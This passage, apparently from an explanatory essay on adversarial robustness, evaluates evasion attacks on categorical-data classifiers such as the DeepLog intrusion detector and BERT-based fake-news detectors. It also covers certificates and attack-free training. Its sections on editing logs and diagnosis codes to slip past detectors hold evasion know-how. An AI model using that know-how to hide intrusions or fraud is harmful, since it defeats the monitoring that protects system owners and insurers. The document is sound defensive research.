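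The main test used HDFS, a set of logs from more than 200 machines running Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. DeepLog trained on 4,855 normal sessions. The test set had 553,366 normal sessions and 15,200 abnormal ones. DeepLog checks each session with a sliding window of ten events and treats it as normal only if every window passes.

| Predictions accepted | Attack | Normal sessions flagged | Abnormal sessions detected |
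|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 31% | 63% |
| 9 | none | 0.13% | 55% |
| 9 | FSGS, in 30% of windows | 100% | 0% |
| 9 | bandit search, in 30% of windows | 94% | 2.6% |

Accepting nine predictions makes DeepLog far more practical, because it cuts false alarms from about 170,000 to about 720. But DeepLog then misses 45% of unaltered abnormal sessions, so many intruders would not need to edit anything to evade it.

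DeepLog misclassified almost every session under attack. The two kinds of error serve different goals. An intruder wants an abnormal session to pass, which requires every window in it to pass. Making a normal session look abnormal is much easier, because one flagged window is enough, but it helps only an attacker who wants to overwhelm analysts with false alarms. Orsini and colleagues list the rise in false alarms under FSGS as 99%, which seems to be the difference in percentage points; the rate rose by a factor of about 770.

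The attack could edit up to five events per window, but this hardly limits the changes to a whole session. A session of 1,000 events has 991 windows. If the attack makes five edits in each of 297 windows (30%), it makes 1,485 edits in total, more than the number of events.

The windows also overlap, so most events appear in ten of them. If the attack edits each window separately, it may replace the same event with a login in one window and a file transfer in the next, but a real log could have only one of them in that position. Orsini and colleagues don't describe a step that keeps the windows consistent. They also don't explain how they chose the 30%, which matters because an abnormal session passes only if the attack changes the right windows. The fall in detection from 55% to 0% therefore shows that DeepLog's predictions are easy to disturb, but not that an intruder could hide every session.

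### Fake-news tests that did use domain resources

Orsini and colleagues also tested fake-news detectors on FakeNewsNet, a set of 369 fake and 409 real articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The attack could replace up to 35% of an article's sentences. The models used either word2vec or BERT to turn text into numbers. They then classified the result with a simple neural network (MLP) or with one that reads the text in order (LSTM). These are the results under FSGS:

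| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, MLP | 92% | 55% | 40% |
| word2vec, LSTM | 85% | 43% | 49% |
| BERT, MLP | 82% | 13% | 84% |
| BERT, LSTM | 83% | 24% | 71% |

They ran a similar test on LIAR, a set of short political statements, where the attack could replace 10% of the words. FSGS reduced the accuracy of six models to between 7% and 20%. But these models were already poor, with only 57% to 62% accuracy on this two-class task without an attack.

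These tests relied on existing domain rules. The paraphrasing program SCPN supplied the alternative sentences, and Paragram-SL999, a collection of word similarities, supplied the alternative words. AdvCat treated each alternative as a category and received only its index. In their appendix, Orsini and colleagues say that these alternatives define the "domain-specific rules" that limit the search. The experiments therefore show that a client can define the alternatives privately and still let an outsider run the search. They provide no evidence about threats for which nobody has defined alternatives.

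The 35% budget is also looser than it sounds. More than 30% of the articles have fewer than three sentences, and 35% of two sentences is less than one sentence. If the attack couldn't change these articles at all, the accuracy of the BERT model with an MLP could hardly have fallen to 13%. The program probably allows at least one change, which is half of a two-sentence article.

The accuracy figures also include attacks that few people would want to make. Someone who spreads a false story wants it to pass as real. But just over half of the articles are real, and their publishers have no reason to rewrite them so that a detector classifies them as fake.

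### What passing or failing a test without rules proves

A test without rules can still provide a guarantee about an attacker whose limits nobody knows. Let $U(x)$ contain every combination of categories within the edit budget, and let $F(x)$ be the feasible set. If every feasible record is also in $U(x)$, then

$$\max_{x'\in F(x)}L(f(x'),y)\;\le\;\max_{x'\in U(x)}L(f(x'),y)$$

An exact search of the larger set can only overstate what the real attacker can achieve. If it finds no evasion, none exists in the feasible set either, whatever the rules turn out to be.

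In the fraud example, the lowest score the fraudster can reach within two edits is 3 when there are no constraints. If the platform flags every record that scores 3 or more, no two-edit attack on this record can succeed, even if the platform knows none of the rules. But a new account alone scores 3, so the platform would flag every new customer. With both rules, the fraudster can't get below 5, so the platform could raise the threshold to 5 and keep the same guarantee. It would then accept a new customer with a free address, a real phone and country B, whom the lower threshold would flag.

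The guarantee also depends on whether $U(x)$ contains everything the attacker can do. A search limited to substitutions may miss some simple attacks. For example, one extra harmless action inserts an event in the log, which can change nine or ten positions in a window of ten, more than a budget of five substitutions allows. The set also excludes a record with a new category if that category isn't in the client's list of codes. Both problems are more likely with a new threat, and neither would show up in the test results.

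A heuristic search gives no such guarantee even if the set is large enough. Bao and colleagues warn that heuristic methods can bring "arbitrarily bad attack results". They include branch-and-bound among these methods. It is exact if it runs to the end, but that can take exponential time. Orsini and colleagues' results for individual DeepLog windows show how much the choice of search matters. Accuracy here means how often the real next event was among the nine most likely predictions:

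| Search on HDFS windows | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No attack | 99% |
| FSGS | 0% |
| SGS | 8.5% |
| Bandit search | 36% |

The 36% that remained under the bandit search reflects the weakness of that search, since FSGS found damaging edits for essentially all of the same windows within the same budget and time limit. A client who ran only the bandit search might wrongly conclude that DeepLog keeps about a third of its accuracy under attack. On logs from a commercial intrusion-prevention product, all three searches left less than 1%, so a client who tested only on those logs would not learn how much the choice of search can matter on other data.

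FSGS isn't always the strongest of the three either. On LIAR, with a budget of 10%, SGS reduced the accuracy of all six models slightly further than FSGS did, even though SGS tests only a random selection of features in each round. One possible reason is that FSGS ran out of time on some statements.

Failing a test without rules is also inconclusive until someone checks the changed records. Suppose that, out of 100 records, an exact method proves that 15 have no evasion within the budget, and a search finds evasions for 60 others. The client decodes those 60 evasions and confirms that 20 of them could exist. If the larger set contains the feasible one, a real attacker can succeed on at least 20 of the records and at most 85. The true number may be far above 20, for the same reason that filtering missed most of the valid attacks on loans in *FraudBench*.

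A test without domain rules might still help a client choose between models. On FakeNewsNet, the word2vec model with an MLP kept the highest accuracy under all three searches. But the searches all used the same paraphrases, so this result doesn't show that the model would come first under different constraints.

### What a changed log or diagnosis code would require

AdvCat's log tests let an attacker replace any event with any other. Orsini and colleagues suggest that an attacker could break into the machines that transfer or store the logs, or intercept the traffic between them, and then alter or delete entries. The research they cite in support changed program code and network packets, not stored logs.

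An attacker who can't reach the logs has to make the system write different ones, which is a very different task.

| Change | If the attacker can edit the logs | If the attacker can't |
|---|---|---|
| Add an event | insert an entry with a plausible time | perform the action |
| Remove an event | delete the entry and hide the gap | avoid the action or find a way to do it that leaves no trace |
| Replace an event | rewrite the entry before the detector reads it | achieve the same step by another action |

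Adding harmless events is probably the easiest option for an attacker without access to the logs. Removing the event that records the malicious step is much harder, because the attacker may need that step. A test that treats every substitution as equally difficult doesn't account for this difference.

An attacker who can edit the logs may find it simpler to delete every trace of the intrusion than to find five substitutions that mislead a neural network. Substitutions become useful if the owner would notice missing entries, but the attacker has to make them before DeepLog reads the window, and a second copy of the log on another machine would reveal them.

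On health records, FEAT succeeded 94% of the time with at most six changes to diagnosis codes, but this figure doesn't take into account who could make those changes. Patients can describe their symptoms differently, but they don't normally enter the codes. Clinics do, and they may have a motive to choose codes for which an insurer pays more. But a clinic can usually change codes only for its own visits, and an auditor can compare them with test results and prescriptions. If the six changes involve visits to several hospitals, the attacker needs access to a shared database or help from several people.

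Even if a hospital knows nothing about a new fraud scheme, it knows which staff can edit which fields. It can use this to write separate rough mutability masks, which mark the fields an attacker can change, for a dishonest clinic, a patient and an intruder with access to the database. Running the same search under each mask would be more informative than one test in which every code can change.

### Proving that no evasion exists

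A certificate is a proof that no record within a given budget changes the model's prediction. It covers every attack algorithm, including those not yet invented, because it applies to the records however an attacker finds them. It also needs no domain rules if it covers every combination of categories.

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (2022), Bao, Han and colleagues use information theory to identify the factors that make a classifier of categorical data vulnerable. They show that a greedy search can efficiently certify robustness for classifiers that meet a mild smoothness condition. They apply the method to neural networks on real data from safety-critical fields, and their experiments confirm that these factors matter in practice.

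The guarantee for greedy search suggests how a failed attack can become a proof. When its conditions hold, greedy search achieves at least a share $1-e^{-\gamma}$ of the best possible gain, where $\gamma$ is the submodularity ratio. Turning this around gives an upper limit on what any attack can gain:

$$\text{best gain}\le\frac{\text{greedy gain}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}$$

Suppose a record starts with a margin of −0.9, so an attack has to gain 0.9 to succeed, and greedy search gains only 0.4 within the budget. If the ratio is 1, no attack can gain more than 0.4/0.632, or about 0.63, so the record is safe. If the ratio is 0.5, the limit is about 1.02, so the failed greedy attack doesn't show that the record is safe.

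The proof therefore depends on knowing that the ratio isn't too small. Orsini and colleagues derive lower limits for it, one of which has this form:

$$\gamma\ge\frac{\lVert\nabla f\rVert+m\zeta/2}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert+M\zeta/2}$$

$\lVert\nabla f\rVert$ is the size of the gradient for the changed features, and $\zeta$ is the number of edits. The constants $m$ and $M$ describe the least and the most that the classifier can depart from a straight-line approximation. For a linear classifier, both are 0 and the ratio is 1. If the gradient has size 1, $m$ is 0, $M$ is 2 and the attacker makes five edits, the limit falls to 1/6. Greedy search is then guaranteed at least 15% of the best gain, so certifying the record in the example would require greedy search to gain less than about 0.14.

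Orsini and colleagues don't report the ratio for any model they tested, so their results can't show how useful such proofs would be in practice. Even if most neural networks meet a smoothness condition, the constants can be too large for a useful certificate.

Randomised smoothing does not need a smooth classifier. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of a record and takes a vote. For images, the alteration is Gaussian noise, which Xu and colleagues point out is hard to apply directly to discrete data. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann, 2020) adapts the method to discrete inputs such as graphs.

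A simple version for categorical records hides features at random. Suppose each copy shows each feature with probability $p$ and hides it otherwise. If an attacker changes $k$ features, a copy stays exactly the same whenever all $k$ of them are hidden, which happens with probability $(1-p)^k$. The attacker can therefore change the vote by at most $1-(1-p)^k$. With two classes, this table gives the share of the vote that the correct class must exceed for a certificate:

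| Chance of showing a feature | One edit | Two edits | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% | 60% | 73% |
| 10% | 60% | 69% | 91% |
| 20% | 70% | 86% | impossible |

This method works for any model, including trees, but the model has to classify records that are mostly blank. If each feature has a 10% chance of being shown, a ten-event window would have one visible event on average, which is probably too few to predict the next one. A program with thousands of signatures would still have hundreds visible, so the method seems better suited to malware. The certificate also applies to the vote rather than the original model, and a practical version has to estimate the vote from a limited number of copies.

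Certificates of this kind count only substitutions, so they don't rule out the inserted log event described earlier. They can also be too conservative. A record may lack a certificate only because of an evasion no attacker could produce, such as a new account with a corporate address.

### Training without a particular attack

Adversarial training prepares a model for records produced by one attack, and a different attack may find weaknesses the first one missed. In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) instead try to reduce the sensitivity that attacks exploit. Their theoretical analysis indicates that the risk of evasion depends strongly on how sensitive the prediction is to each feature and where the classifier's decision boundary lies. They propose measuring both with Integrated Gradient-Smoothed Gradient (IGSG).

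The name refers to two established ways of measuring a model's sensitivity. A smoothed gradient averages the gradient over noisy copies of a record, so that one unusual point doesn't dominate the result. An integrated gradient adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline record $\bar x$ to the actual record $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(\bar x+t(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

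Adding up the gradient in this way suits categorical data because a substitution is a large change. Suppose a neural network gives a transaction a fraud probability of 0.95 with an emulator and 0.20 with a phone, and almost all of the drop occurs halfway between the two encodings. The gradient at the original record is close to 0, so the device wrongly appears to hardly matter. With the phone record as the baseline, the integrated gradients add up to the full difference of 0.75.

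Zhou and colleagues add a penalty based on IGSG to the training loss, which discourages the network from depending too heavily on individual categories. This could help on data such as the intrusion logs, where one position dominates the prediction, because an attacker has to make more changes when the model relies on many positions.

In tests on categorical datasets from several fields, IGSG's accuracy under attack was on average about 0.4% to 12.2% higher than that of the best existing training methods. The improvement was clearest on datasets with many features, but the lower end is too small to matter much. IGSG removes the need to choose an attack for training, but these tests still relied on heuristic attacks, so a stronger search could find evasions they missed.

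The method also relies on gradients, so it doesn't apply directly to tree ensembles. Kireev and colleagues' robust embeddings do transfer to trees, but their training uses prices for the attacker's edits, and the defender may have no basis for setting those prices in a zero-day setting.

A penalty that treats every category as changeable can keep the model from using evidence that fraudsters can't yet fake, such as the age of an account. Price estimates that are too low can have the same effect. The lost accuracy is worthwhile only if a market for aged accounts appears.

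Lower sensitivity could also make it harder to detect intrusions that are absent from the training data. A new intrusion may leave only one unusual event in a log, and a model that resists single edits may give that event too little weight. A defender could test for this by leaving a known type of intrusion out of the training data and measuring how often the detector finds it, first without edits and then under attack. Analysts already know this type of intrusion, so they could write its domain rules but withhold them from the tester until the search for evasions is over. Applying the rules afterwards would show how many of the reported evasions were impossible, and a second search using the rules would show how many real ones the tester had missed.
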